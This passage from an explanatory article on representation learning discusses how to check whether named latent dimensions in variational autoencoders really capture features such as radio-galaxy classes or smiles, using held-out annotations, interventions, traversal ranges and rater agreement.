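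Causal mediation analysis, another method from earlier work on images, did not show where the models processed each group. The method freezes one layer of the encoder and measures how much of an input's effect disappears. Almost all of the effect disappeared whichever layer the researchers froze, because every signal had to pass through every layer. The same happened on dSprites, so the cause was the encoder's design, not the type of data.

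### A category that astronomers use

A model can work reasonably well even if expert categories don't correspond to single latent dimensions. In *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy*, Alphonse and Scaife (2026) trained a beta-VAE with eight latent dimensions and β = 2.3 on images of radio galaxies. Astronomers divide these galaxies into two main classes. Type I is brightest near the centre, and type II is brightest towards the outer edges.

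The training images had no class labels, but experts had labelled a separate set of 1,256 galaxies. Alphonse and Scaife found that the classes changed gradually across the latent space, and no single dimension represented them. This is reasonable, because the original definition of the classes measures the distance between the brightest regions as a fraction of the galaxy's full length, then divides the galaxies at 0.5. There is no particular reason for a model that learns continuous variation to put a boundary there, or to keep this ratio separate from other aspects of shape.

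### How to test a name

Researchers often look at a dimension's traversals or, as with LDVAE, at the genes with the largest loadings, and then name the dimension. But almost any set of changes will suggest some name, and nothing afterwards can show that the name is wrong. It is better to write the name down first and then use it to make a prediction that could fail.

One way to check a dimension's name is to compare the dimension with annotations of new data. The annotations should cover plausible alternatives as well as the named feature. Suppose that in a set of photographs, 80% of people wearing sunglasses are smiling, compared with 40% of everyone else. A dimension that responds only to sunglasses would then appear to predict smiling. To test the name "smile", we can compare smiling and unsmiling people who are not wearing sunglasses. If the dimension has the same average value for both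 groups, the name is wrong.

The new data must also be separate from the data that suggested the name. With 20 latent dimensions and 50 candidate names, there are 1,000 possible pairs, and about 50 would pass a 5% significance test by chance. It also helps to compare results with a baseline, as Wang, Tan and Gerstein (2026) did in *Learning Disentangled Representations with Quantum Variational Autoencoders*. They predicted known factors from single parts of a quantum model's code and divided each prediction error by the error from random codes.

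Interventions are more demanding tests. We can test the encoder by treating cells with interferon, which should change the value of a dimension that represents the interferon response and leave most other dimensions unchanged. We can test the decoder by changing a latent value and measuring the output with a tool that was not trained on the same latent dimensions, such as a separate smile detector.

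Traversals often run from −3 to 3. If a dimension's values normally stay within a few tenths of zero, it never reaches these extremes in real data, so the images at either end may show effects that it does not have in practice. Roy and colleagues calculate that a fixed range exaggerates a dimension's effect tenfold if its typical spread is 0.1 and the decoder is roughly linear.

In a third kind of test, several people name the dimension without seeing one another's answers. Agreement can be low even on simple questions. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) assigned eight people to each dimension from image-recognition models and asked whether it reflected the meaning of the pictures, their visual properties, both or neither. Individual raters chose the majority answer 65% of the time, and when the researchers split the raters in half, the two groups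 reached the same majority answer only 57% of the time.

Agreement above chance does not show that the model's dimensions are easier to recognise than other directions. People might agree equally often about random directions through the same latent space, since a rotated dimension can also produce a recognisable change. To test this, raters should see random directions mixed in with the model's own dimensions, without knowing which are which. The 300 people who named beta-VAE's face dimensions were not shown random directions for comparison.

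The slider task could test the names more directly. One group would get the sliders with their proposed names, and another would get the same sliders with the names shuffled. If the first group did not match targets faster, they would have learned nothing useful about the model from the names.
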